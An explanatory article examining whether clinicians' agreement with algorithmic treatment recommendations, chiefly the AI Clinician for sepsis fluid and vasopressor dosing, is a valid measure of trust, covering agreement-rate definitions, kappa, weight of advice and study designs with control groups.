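# Clinician agreement with algorithm recommendations as a measure of trust in clinical decision support

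## Decision support, trust and the agreement rate

Clinical decision support is software that uses data about a patient to inform or advise the treating clinician. Some of these programs recommend an action, such as a dose of fluid or a drug. Their makers and the researchers who test them often report an agreement rate, which is the share of decisions in which the clinician's action matches the recommendation, under a stated rule for what counts as a match. Whether this rate measures trust depends on what else can make a clinician's choice match the software's. Researchers have studied that question most closely in the treatment of sepsis in intensive care.

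Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection injures its own organs. It affects more than 1.7 million adults a year in the United States and is the leading cause of death in hospitals there, according to Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. Antibiotics treat the infection, while intravenous fluids and vasopressors keep blood flowing to the organs. Fluids add volume to the circulation, and vasopressors such as norepinephrine raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. However, excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can contribute to irregular heart rhythms, as Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) note in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*.

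A patient with sepsis, for example, still has low blood pressure after a first round of fluid, and the physician is inclined to give another 500 mL. The algorithm instead recommends withholding the fluid and starting a low dose of norepinephrine. The physician can give the fluid anyway, start the norepinephrine, or do some of each. A researcher reviewing the chart later can record whether the decision matched the recommendation, but cannot tell from that alone why the physician made it or whether the other treatment would have been better for the patient.

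### Advice without an answer key

Most decision support programs make predictions or diagnoses. A program may check a radiograph for cancer, or estimate the chance that a patient will deteriorate overnight. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that such programs have a "ground truth", an answer that is either known or supplied by expert annotators. Researchers can therefore calculate accuracy, the share of cases in which the output matches that answer.

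Software that recommends treatment usually cannot be checked against a set of known correct answers. The evidence may be thin, or experts may disagree. Treatment also involves a series of decisions, so a death on the fifth day may be partly due to a choice made on the first. Surgery also presents this difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, a study of fluid and vasopressor doses during operations, describes its setting as one with no universally agreed right treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues write that some strategies for treating sepsis do lead to fewer deaths than others, but a clinician cannot necessarily know at the time which choice is better. One of their examples is whether to start vasopressors early or favour fluids first.

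A randomised trial called ARISE FLUIDS has since tested almost exactly that choice. Under its protocol, *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, staff treating the vasopressor group stopped fluid resuscitation at once and adjusted a vasopressor infusion to reach a target blood pressure. They could also give 250 mL doses of fluid if the patient needed them. The other group received a larger initial volume of fluid, and a vasopressor later if required. More patients died in the vasopressor group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians commenting on the results for the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal did not conclude that the two strategies are equivalent. One intensive care specialist objected that the main outcome, days alive and out of hospital, concealed the difference in deaths. Another commentator said that, until a large enough trial shows otherwise,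 generous early fluid may still offer a substantially better chance of survival.

The current international sepsis guideline, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026), contains 129 statements, 46 of them on matters that earlier editions had not addressed. But guidelines are written for groups of patients, so they give only limited help to the physician in the example, whose patient may also have a failing heart or damaged kidneys.

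Researchers who cannot calculate a treatment program's accuracy can instead measure how often its recommendations match clinicians' choices. This agreement rate is easy to calculate because hospital records already contain those choices, and it requires no control group or wait to see which patients survive. It also has some credibility because expert consensus often serves as the answer key in diagnosis. A diagnostic program that departs from a sound answer key is wrong, but when a treatment program disagrees with a clinician, either may be wrong or both choices may be acceptable. A program also has to disagree with clinicians sometimes if it is to improve on their treatment decisions.

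### Trust, reliance and agreement

In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (2025), a systematic review of 27 studies, Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues note that researchers have treated accepting a recommendation, or agreeing with it at once, as a "passive" indicator of trust. This inference is weak because it doesn't separate the attitude of trust from the behaviour of agreeing.

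The standard account of that separation comes from engineering and predates modern clinical AI. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed research on pilots, ship crews and plant operators, and defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. Both conditions matter because someone who can check every answer without effort, or who loses nothing if the answer is wrong, does not need trust.

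Lee and See placed this attitude in a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. The physician may believe that the software has done well with similar patients, become willing to depend on it, decide to start norepinephrine, and then start it. Other factors can interfere at any step. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, and others for whom the effort outweighs the benefit. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect behaviour. They concluded that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, and warned that researchers who define trust as a behaviour will confuse its effects with those of other influences on behaviour.

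Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) instead define trust as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. *Trust Us*, a conference paper on the two definitions, reconciles them by proposing that a person forms this intention by weighing trust as an attitude against the perceived risk. A physician might therefore follow the software's recommendation for a small dose of fluid but reject one for a large dose of vasopressor because the risk seems greater. The agreement rate would then differ between the two kinds of decision even though the physician's attitude toward the software had not changed.

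For clinical software, trust is an attitude of willingness to depend on the software when its advice may be wrong and the outcome matters. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the recommendation change what one does. Agreement is a match between the action the software recommended and the action the clinician took. If the physician in the example had been about to start norepinephrine anyway, the record would show agreement even though the physician had not relied on the software. If the screen had persuaded the physician but no infusion pump was free, the record would show disagreement even though the physician trusted the recommendation. To detect reliance, a researcher needs to know what the clinician would have done without the recommendation, and ordinary hospital records seldom contain that information.

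More reliance is not always better. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and how operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. These failures are called misuse (relying on automation where it performs poorly) and disuse (rejecting automation that is capable of the task). Both are more likely when trust is poorly calibrated, meaning that it exceeds or falls short of the system's capabilities. Trust can also have what Lee and See call poor resolution, meaning that it hardly changes with how capable the system is. This is true of a physician who is about as confident in the software on cases it handles badly as on those it handles well, and of a sceptic who dismisses all of its advice.

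Appropriate reliance means following good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. Suppose software makes ten recommendations, seven good and three bad. One clinician follows the seven good ones and rejects the rest. A colleague follows all three bad ones and only four of the good. Both have an agreement rate of 70 percent, though the first has made no mistakes and the second has made six. Telling them apart requires knowing which recommendations were good, and this is not known in sepsis.

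### The AI Clinician

The sepsis research centres on the AI Clinician, a program that a team led from Imperial College London published in 2018. It uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program works out, from the results of many sequences of decisions, which action to take in each situation. The AI Clinician learned only from existing patient records. Its developers used 48 clinical variables for 96,156 adults with sepsis in two American intensive care databases, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. They built the model on the smaller database, from a Boston teaching hospital, and tested it on the larger.

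They first divided each patient's stay into 4-hour periods. For each period they had a snapshot of vital signs, laboratory values and similar data, along with the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose the patient received. A clustering algorithm then sorted the snapshots from the Boston records into 750 groups by similarity. The software treats each group as a single patient state, and a patient moves through a succession of states as the illness develops. Two patients in the same state get the same recommendation, even if a doctor would see important differences between them.

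The developers also simplified the treatments by dividing the fluid given over four hours into five levels: none, up to about 50 mL, 50 to 180 mL, 180 to 530 mL, and more than 530 mL. The four levels above zero each cover a quarter of the nonzero doses in the records. Vasopressor doses were divided the same way, so there are 25 possible actions, each combining a fluid level with a vasopressor level. The physician's plan in the example, 500 mL of fluid and no vasopressor, is one of these actions, and the recommendation on the screen is another.

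Next came the task of putting a value on each action in each state. The developers counted how often patients in a given state who received a given action moved to each other state over the following period, and they attached a reward of +100 to survival and a penalty of −100 to death at the end of the sequence. The value of action *a* in state *s* is then

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ V(s′)]

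where the sum runs over all the states *s′* that might come next. T is the probability of moving to *s′*, R is any reward or penalty on arrival, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available from there. The discount factor γ, which the developers set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones. Leaving the discount aside, a value of 40 corresponds to a 70 percent chance of survival, since 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40.

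A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to each patient state. The AI Clinician's policy picks the action with the highest estimated value. If fluid scored 40 for the patient in the example and norepinephrine scored 42, the software would recommend norepinephrine. It would make the same recommendation if the scores were 40 and 80, so a clinician who sees only the recommendation cannot tell whether the scores were close.

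The values are estimates based on what clinicians happened to do. They can mislead if doctors chose treatments for reasons missing from the record, and the 2026 review observes that the assumption that there are no such reasons rarely holds. To rule out the most unusual advice, the developers let the software choose only among actions that clinicians had taken fairly often, as Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The recommended actions could still be uncommon. In 513 of the 750 states, they matched more than 5 percent of the decisions in the training data, and in the other 237 they matched 5 percent or less. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians had given, which is the disagreement in the opening example. The developers also reported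 that mortality was lowest where the doses given matched the software's, a claim that needs separate examination.

### After 2018

The AI Clinician was influential, but critics objected that early models of its kind recommended nonsensical actions and undertreated the sickest patients. Komorowski and colleagues replied that theirs was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Other groups have since built models with newer methods. Sivaraman and colleagues report that, eight years after the AI Clinician, no hospital has adopted a sepsis treatment recommender, because of concerns about bias and a poor fit with how experts decide. They add that it remains unclear whether recommendations learned from current records can ever lead to better outcomes than clinicians achieve. The 2026 review lists the absence of prospective randomised trials as a major barrier.

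One successor, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), addressed the narrower question of when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already on norepinephrine. It used the records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals, and its model recommended starting vasopressin more often than clinicians had. In November 2026, *Septischer Schock* in Deutsches Ärzteblatt reported on a randomised trial in which starting vasopressin earlier reduced neither deaths nor other bad outcomes. The trial gives no support to a general preference for starting sooner, but it did not test the model's rule, so the model may still be right about particular patients.

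The Imperial College London team planned to move from old records to working hospitals in two stages. In *AI Clinician XP1*, the software ran in "shadow mode" at two British hospital trusts, and researchers compared its recommendations with the decisions of duty clinicians who never saw them. This comparison measures unaided agreement, the agreement rate when clinicians have not seen the recommendation. Trust in the software cannot explain a high or low rate, because the software could not influence the decisions.

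Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* is the planned second stage, in which the software will run in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. Its registry entry lists the study as not yet recruiting, and no results have appeared. At each recommendation, doctors will say whether the dose seems appropriate, too high or too low, whether they will change their prescription because of it, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give that dose automatically. A doctor could easily call a dose appropriate, leave the prescription unchanged and still want to stop the machine. The first answer measures agreement and the second measures reliance. The third comes closest to measuring trust, because it shows whether the doctor would let the software act when a mistake could hurt the patient.

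Most studies have only the first kind of answer, or a match that researchers worked out afterwards from the chart. Three questions determine what such data can support. Does agreement indicate trust, given that clinicians have other reasons for their choices? How does agreement vary across patients, from those whom nearly every doctor would treat the same way to those on whom experts disagree? How does showing clinicians an agreement rate during a decision affect that decision?

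## How an agreement rate is calculated

Researchers calculate an agreement rate by dividing the number of clinician decisions that match the algorithm's recommendations by the total number of decisions counted. They first have to decide which decisions to count and what qualifies as a match. Two teams with the same charts can make these choices differently and report very different rates, and both rates may have little to do with how much the software influenced clinicians.

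### Which decisions count

In *Anticancer Dose Adjustment for Patients with Renal and Hepatic Dysfunction*, a guideline for adjusting cancer drug doses produced 392 recommendations, of which physicians answered 320. They accepted 315 of those, or 98.4 percent, and rejected five. The rate for all 392 was 80 percent if they disregarded the other 72, and nearly 99 percent if they followed them all. Leaving out unanswered recommendations is risky because a physician who is unconvinced or busy may well not answer.

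Sepsis software makes a new recommendation every few hours, so patients who stay longer count for more in the agreement rate. With 4-hour periods, a three-day stay contributes 18 decisions and a one-day stay contributes six. Many of the 18 may hardly be decisions, because the norepinephrine keeps running overnight at the same rate. A physician who keeps disagreeing with the software about one patient can add a dozen mismatches to the total. Researchers can calculate a rate for each patient first and then average those rates, but this gives a different agreement rate.

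The agreement rate also depends on which patients are included. Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020), in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, tested a successor to the AI Clinician on records in which only 35 percent of patients had received a vasopressor. A random sample might have contained too few vasopressor doses to compare, so they required at least half of the selected patients to have received the drug. This was a sensible way to test the software, but agreement in such a sample is not an estimate of agreement across a whole intensive care unit.

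### What counts as a match

Recommendations often have several parts. *Adherence to recommendations of inpatient geriatric consultation teams*, a study of specialist advice on older hospital patients, counted a recommendation as followed only if staff followed it completely. *Which factors affect the implementation of geriatric recommendations by primary care physicians?* gave credit for each part followed. In its worked example, specialists advise a physician to add two drugs and stop three, and the physician adds one and stops one, which scores 40 percent. Under the stricter rule, the same response would score zero if the whole plan counted as a single recommendation.

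Each of the AI Clinician's 25 actions also has two parts, a fluid level and a vasopressor level. Suppose the physician in the opening example gives 250 mL of fluid, between the planned 500 mL and the recommended zero, and starts norepinephrine at the recommended level. Whether this counts as agreement depends on the rule. The last column of the table shows how often two parties would match if each picked one of the 25 actions at random.

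| Rule for a match | Does the compromise match? | Matches from random picks |
|---|---|---|
| Same level of both drugs | No | 4% |
| Same vasopressor level | Yes | 20% |
| Within one level on both drugs | No, the fluid is three levels off | 27% |
| Same level of at least one drug | Yes | 36% |

A researcher could also count any move in the recommended direction as agreement. The compromise would then count, since the physician gave less fluid and more vasopressor than planned. This rule requires a record of the original plan. A looser rule always gives a rate at least as high as a stricter one on the same data, so a rate means little unless the rule is reported with it.

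### Agreement before and after the advice

When an agreement rate is used to measure trust, the most important detail is whether the clinicians had seen the recommendation. In a retrospective study, researchers run the software on old records, so the clinicians cannot have seen its recommendations. In a prospective study, researchers run it on current patients, but the clinicians may still not see its output, as in the shadow-mode study at two British hospital trusts. If they don't see it, a prospective study also measures unaided agreement, which does not reflect the software's influence.

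Suppose instead that clinicians first decide alone, then see the recommendation and decide again. Let *a* be the unaided agreement, the share of first decisions that match. Let *s* be the switching rate, the share of initially different decisions that change to match the recommendation. A few clinicians may also move the other way, so let *r* be the share of initially matching decisions that stop matching. (The letters *a* and *s* no longer stand for an action and a state, as they did in the AI Clinician's formula.) The final agreement rate *A* has two sources: first decisions that matched and stayed put, which make up a(1 − r) of the total, and decisions that switched, which make up (1 − a)s. Adding them gives

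A = a + (1 − a)s − ar

Two hypothetical hospitals both report 80 percent agreement, and *r* is zero at both. At the first, *a* is 0.78 and *s* is 0.09, so A = 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.09, or about 0.80. At the second, *a* is 0.20 and *s* is 0.75, so A = 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.80. The software changed about two of every 100 decisions at the first hospital and 60 of every 100 at the second. When *r* is zero, a final rate of 80 percent is compatible with any unaided rate (*a*) from zero to 80 percent, with the switching rate (*s*) falling from 80 percent to zero as the unaided rate rises.

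In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eight of them recorded their own findings before seeing those of an AI program. Their final answers matched the program's 89 percent of the time, mostly because they had already agreed with it rather than because they deferred to it. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, 65 toward the program and five away from it, so they must have agreed with it about 88 percent of the time before seeing its findings. Where they had first differed from the program, they switched to its answer only about 5 percent of the time.

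Experiments on AI advice often report the agreement rate *A* and the switching rate *s* together. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 such experiments and found that eight reported an agreement rate and eight a switching rate. They excluded studies that measured reliance only with such rates, because neither rate reflects whether the advice was correct. Even a switching rate measures reliance rather than trust, since a clinician may switch because they trust the software or because contesting the recommendation would take too long.

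### Agreement by chance

Some matches occur by chance because the software and clinicians both usually choose the same option. Suppose the software recommends no vasopressor in 90 percent of cases, and clinicians independently choose no vasopressor in 90 percent, with neither considering the patient's needs. Both will choose no vasopressor in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of cases and a vasopressor in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, so they will match in 82 percent of cases by chance.

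Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that could have been achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, an observed agreement of 90 percent gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If the software and the clinicians had each chosen a vasopressor half the time, chance agreement would have been 50 percent, and the same observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

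The X-ray experiment shows how large the correction can be. The program marked 11 percent of findings as present and the radiologists marked 14 percent, so they would have matched about 78 percent of the time by chance. The radiologists who answered first agreed with the program 89 percent of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.50 by this formula.

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but not for agreement that occurs because clinicians and software respond to the same facts. For example, very low blood pressure will lead both toward a vasopressor. A doctor who has never heard of the software could therefore have a kappa of 1 with it. Pooling very different patient states can also raise kappa, because easy cases at both extremes add agreement that appears to exceed chance. Kappa is useful for judging how similar two sets of decisions are, but it is no better than the plain agreement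 rate at showing whether the software influenced the clinician.

### Doses and degrees

A count of matches under a strict rule treats a near miss and a flat refusal alike. For doses, researchers can use a graded measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

The physician who planned 500 mL, saw a recommendation of zero and gave 250 mL gave the advice a weight of (250 − 500) ÷ (0 − 500) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how people with schizophrenia take advice, notes that the weight is undefined when the first answer already equals the advice, because keeping that answer and following the advice are then the same act. The weight falls below 0 when someone moves away from the advice and exceeds 1 when they overshoot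 it.

The weight of advice therefore automatically excludes decisions where the clinician's initial judgment already matched the algorithm's recommendation. This makes it much better than an agreement rate for detecting influence, but at the first of the two hospitals above it would cover only 22 of every 100 decisions.

*An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* applied the measure to clinicians, who estimated how likely patients with advanced cancer were to die soon, saw advice, and could then revise their estimates. They gave an average weight of 0.44 to advice from an algorithm and 0.31 to advice from another clinician. The average final estimate was about 69 percent in both groups, so comparing only the final estimates would not have shown this difference. Individual weights varied a great deal, and different kinds of reliance can produce the same average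 of 0.44. Everyone might move a little less than halfway towards the advice, or some people might adopt it while others ignore it.

Li and colleagues wanted a measure that also allowed for clinicians' uncertainty about their own choices. They showed three intensive care consultants the records of 10 patients and asked for doses of fluid and vasopressor. Each answer consisted of a mean and a variance, which together define a bell curve over possible doses. For any dose *x*, whether it came from the software or the original chart, the researchers could then calculate two scores:

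P-score = average height of the consultants' curves at *x*

C-score = share of consultants whose curve at *x* is at least 0.01 high

The P-score is high when *x* is close to what the consultants would have chosen. The C-score is less strict because it measures only how many of them would find *x* acceptable given their own uncertainty. Two doses can have the same C-score and very different P-scores if both are reasonable but one is the obvious choice. The researchers also reported a "zero count", the share of cases in which all three consultants found a dose unacceptable.

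| Drug and score | Dose in the chart | AI Clinician | Successor program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, P-score | 0.454 | 0.434 | 0.448 |
| Fluid, C-score | 0.578 | 0.622 | 0.644 |
| Fluid, zero count | 0.133 | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| Vasopressor, P-score | 0.584 | 0.286 | 0.488 |
| Vasopressor, C-score | 0.700 | 0.467 | 0.644 |
| Vasopressor, zero count | 0.033 | 0.233 | 0.033 |

The chart column is a useful baseline because it shows how well doctors' doses agree with those of other doctors. By the C-score, the consultants found both programs' fluid doses acceptable slightly more often than the original doctors' doses. Nearly a quarter of the AI Clinician's vasopressor doses were unacceptable to all three consultants, compared with about 3 percent of those in the charts.

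Li and colleagues called this a small pilot, and three consultants are too few to support firm conclusions. A consultant who is less sure will usually accept a wider range of doses, so a C-score can rise because the clinicians are uncertain, even if the advice is no better. The height of a bell curve also depends on the units of the dose, which makes scores hard to compare between studies. The consultants did not see the software's recommendations before choosing, so all of these figures measure unaided agreement.

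In the same paper, Li and colleagues wrote that for clinicians to trust the advice, it must be similar enough to their own decisions to seem safe and reasonable, but different enough to improve care. If *a*, the unaided agreement rate, were 1, there would be no differing decisions to switch, so the ideal rate is below 100 percent, but nobody can determine the exact figure from the scores alone.

### Agreement with old records

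Developers of sepsis software still use agreement with old charts as evidence about their programs. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, compared two programs that learned to choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor from the same Boston records used to develop the AI Clinician. One program used a standard reinforcement learning method. The other added a penalty for actions unlike those in the records, to reduce overestimates of the value of treatments that were rare or absent there.

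Wanjari reported three measures of agreement. Policy–clinician agreement, the ordinary agreement rate, was 68.7 percent for the standard program and 64.2 percent for the modified one. The second measure, the average probability that the program assigned to the clinician's action, was 0.574 and 0.568, respectively. It gives partial credit, so if a program assigns 0.51 to one action and 0.49 to the clinician's, the decision counts as 0.49 rather than as a mismatch, as it would in the ordinary rate. The third measure, terminal agreement, covers only the last few decisions before a patient left intensive care or died. It was 75.0 percent for the standard program and 86.4 percent for the modified one.

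The modified program therefore agreed with clinicians less than the standard program did overall but more at the end, and Wanjari counts both results in its favour. Wanjari attributes the lower overall rate to attempts to improve on routine care. The standard program mostly copied the clinicians, and only the modified one chose slightly better actions than they had, according to the programs' own estimates of value. Wanjari takes the higher rate at the end as evidence that the modified program could bring a patient to discharge and respond to a crisis.

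This is possible, but the agreement rates do not establish it. A patient who is about to leave intensive care may need no vasopressor and little fluid, which makes the clinician's decision easy to match. A patient who is about to die may have received treatment that failed. The terminal rate combines both kinds of patient, and correcting for chance would help show how difficult the matches were. It is also risky to interpret high agreement as a sign of safety and low agreement as a sign of improvement, because almost any result would then count in the algorithm's favor.

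Agreement with records can also come partly from training. Li and colleagues, for example, rewarded their program for imitating clinicians, to keep its advice close to familiar practice. This precaution is reasonable, but it accounts for some of the program's later agreement with clinicians.

No clinician saw the advice from either of Wanjari's programs, so the 86.4 percent is a value of *a* and cannot measure trust. The data cannot be used to calculate *s*.

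### Designs that isolate influence

Researchers can find out what clinicians would have done without the advice by including a control group that never sees it. In *Effects of patients' hospital discharge preferences on uptake of clinical decision support*, Cox, Leeds and colleagues (2021) asked 38 medical students to decide, day by day, when to discharge eight surgical patients. The records came from real patients, and people trained to simulate patients played their parts. Half of the sessions included software that estimated the risk of readmission and, when the estimate was clear enough, recommended discharge or a longer stay.

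Students who saw the recommendations matched them 63 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent in the control group. This difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.47). Without the control group, readers might have mistaken the 63 percent agreement rate for a fair degree of trust in the software.

The overall rate also didn't show which advice influenced students. The software advised against discharge for only one patient on one day, and almost every student in either group kept that patient in hospital. When it advised discharge, agreement was 48 percent among students who saw the advice and 38 percent among those who did not (p = 0.08). If no student moved away from the advice, about 16 percent of those who would otherwise have disagreed with it switched to agreeing (0.10 ÷ 0.62). Students with the software also discharged patients about three-quarters of a day earlier on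 average, a difference that would seldom arise by chance (p = 0.015). The software therefore probably did influence students, even though this barely showed in the overall agreement rate.

Researchers can make the same comparison with real patients by writing recommendations for everyone and delivering only half. Aklilu, Menez and colleagues did this with about 4,000 hospital patients in *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (2024). The advice came from a physician and a pharmacist instead of software, according to Healio's *Kidney care recommendations not alerts increased best practices for hospitalized adults* (2024). Within 24 hours, clinicians had carried out 33.8 percent of the recommendations they received and 24.3 percent of those they did not receive. So about seven in ten of the matches in the first group would probably have happened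 without the advice. Pharmacy Times' *Early Nephrology Consultation Triggered by AI Fails to Prevent Acute Kidney Injury* (2026) omits this baseline and gives only the 33.8 percent.

*Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* (Churpek, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that sent kidney specialists to patients whom a machine-learning model had identified as high-risk. In usual care, the specialists came only when the patient's own doctors asked. Pharmacy Times reports that clinicians completely followed 41 percent of the recommendations on drugs and fluids after the model-triggered visits, compared with 68 percent in usual care. Clinicians in both groups had seen advice, so usual care provides no baseline for what they would have done without it, and the difference between the two rates does not measure the effect of seeing advice. Doctors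 who ask for advice may be readier to take it, and the researchers suggest that advice given before the kidneys are visibly injured may seem less urgent.

Even a true control group measures only the net change in agreement, (1 − a)s − ar. Here a is the share of decisions that match the recommendation when clinicians don't see it, s is the share of differing decisions that switch to match it when they do, and r is the share of matching decisions that move away. If a is 50 percent and s and r are both 30 percent, agreement stays at 50 percent, although the software has changed 30 percent of all decisions.

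Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that *r* is zero. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets on tasks with known answers, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. They estimated the switching rate as (A − a) ÷ (1 − a) where separate groups had worked with and without advice, and set it to zero for any case on which a group moved away from the advice. The available evidence mostly supports the assumption that *r* is zero. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants whose first answer matched the AI's changed it in only six of 375 cases, and the radiologists who answered first did so even more rarely. For drug doses, which a physician can adjust in either direction after a second look, *r* may not be so small.

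Recording a first choice before the advice appears avoids the assumption, because researchers can then see each person's switches in both directions. The definition of reliance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) requires access to the person's own prediction. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used this design at least in part. The design is also practical in intensive care. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, physicians entered doses before seeing the software's and then changed their prescriptions in 46 percent of trials. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, another sepsis experiment, instead used a baseline group without advice and measured how far each doctor's dose was from the recommended one.

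Berger and colleagues used recorded first choices to see how people treated advice they disagreed with, and combined these observations with their estimates from the control groups. Across the ten datasets, people and AI initially differed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. On these figures, seeing the advice raised agreement by only about ten percentage points, from roughly 67 percent.

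Recording a first choice can change the behaviour under study. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, the 11 radiologists who saw the AI program's findings from the start gave answers that matched it 91 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for those who had to answer first. The gap was wider for findings that the program marked as present, where agreement was 71 percent and 65 percent respectively. These are small differences among 19 people, but they make sense. Radiologists may be reluctant to revise an answer they have already written down, and may start from the software's answer if they see it first. A study that asks for a first choice may therefore underestimate the software's influence in ordinary use, where the recommendation often appears alongside the chart.

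Unaided agreement can also change as clinicians learn from the software. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a program at clinics in Nairobi that shows a red warning when it finds a serious problem in a clinician's notes or plans. Among clinicians who had the program, the share of visits that initially set off a red warning fell from 45 to 35 percent during the study. The researchers concluded that clinicians had learned to avoid the warnings in advance. If clinicians learn what a sepsis program tends to recommend in the same way, their first choices will match its recommendations more often, and a study that counts only switches will miss this influence. Comparing them over the same months with a control group that has never used the software would help to reveal it.

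## What besides trust makes clinicians agree or disagree

A control group can show that software changed clinicians' decisions, but not why. A physician who follows a recommendation to switch from fluid to norepinephrine may trust it, lack time to work through the case again, or worry about having to defend a different choice later. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because a physician can trust the software in general and still have a good reason to depart from it with a particular patient.

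### Agreement without trust

Clinicians who choose to consult the software may agree with it only because they had already reached the same conclusion. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), trainee general practitioners in Germany typically said they worked out their own diagnosis first and then used a language model to check it. One of them said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Choosing to consult the model may reflect some trust in it, but a match between the two diagnoses is no further evidence of trust.

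Habit can also produce a match. Staff in an intensive care unit that routinely starts norepinephrine early will often match a program that favours vasopressors, whatever they think of the program. Staff in a unit that gives generous fluid first will often disagree with it. The ordering screen can have an effect too. If the software fills in its recommended dose, some physicians who would have chosen a slightly different dose will leave it there because the difference seems too small to be worth retyping.

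Clinicians also consider which mistake would be worse. In *Decision effect of a deep-learning model* (2022), emergency physicians decided whether to order head scans for injured children, with suggestions from a program that predicts bleeding inside the skull. They accepted its positive suggestions more readily, while their response to negative ones varied with their age and experience. An unnecessary scan exposes a child to radiation, but a missed bleed can be fatal, so even a doctor who doubts the program may order the scan as a precaution. The physicians may also have trusted its positive suggestions more. Either way, the agreement rate would depend partly on how many positive suggestions the program made.

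### Trust without agreement

A program can use only the information in the record, and clinicians at the bedside usually have more. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant about a program called CONCERN. The program uses nurses' notes and charting patterns to estimate a hospital patient's risk of deteriorating, and shows it as a green, yellow or red circle. It does not recommend actions.

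The clinicians gave several reasons why they might know better than the program. Nurses fall behind with their notes in an emergency, which is when the notes would matter most. One nurse mentioned a heart transplant patient whose fast pulse would be abnormal in most people but was normal for that patient. A physician described someone with infections in a rib, a shoulder and a knee at once, and doubted that the training data could include enough similar patients.

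The physician in the sepsis example might likewise reject the software's recommendation of norepinephrine after noticing that it is based on a low blood pressure reading from a faulty sensor. The physician may still be willing to depend on the software whenever the readings are right.

Patients' wishes can also lead clinicians to disagree with a recommendation. The AI Clinician's rewards and penalties did not account for what a patient would accept in order to survive. If a patient near the end of life has declined further invasive treatment, the physician can accept the software's estimate that norepinephrine offers the best chance of survival and still withhold it.

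Researchers could distinguish these cases from distrust by asking clinicians for a reason whenever they disagree. But busy clinicians may pick whichever reason is quickest to select, and the question makes disagreeing take longer than agreeing.

### Agreement as a cause of trust

The CONCERN interviews also suggest that trust can result from agreement. The clinicians could not immediately check a prediction, so they mostly judged the program's accuracy against their own impression of the patient. One nurse felt good about the score because it had closely followed how a patient was doing. Another said trust could suffer if the score stayed green for a patient who worried them. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that trust grows when the score matches the clinician's impression and erodes when it doesn't.

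This makes a correlation between trust and agreement difficult to interpret. A physician who trained in a hospital that limits fluids will agree with a program like the AI Clinician fairly often from the first day, and may come to trust it for that reason. A colleague who prefers to give more fluid will disagree with it repeatedly and trust it less. Researchers who surveyed both would find that the physician who agreed more also trusted more, even if trust had not changed any decisions. A better test is to measure trust before clinicians see their first recommendation, then check whether it predicts how often they switch to what the program recommends.

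Some nurses also tried to make CONCERN's score match their own judgment. They knew that it used their documentation, and one described trying to enter information that would make the score reflect a concern about a patient. This did not always work. When it does, agreement rises because the score has moved toward the clinician's view, without the clinician relying on it.

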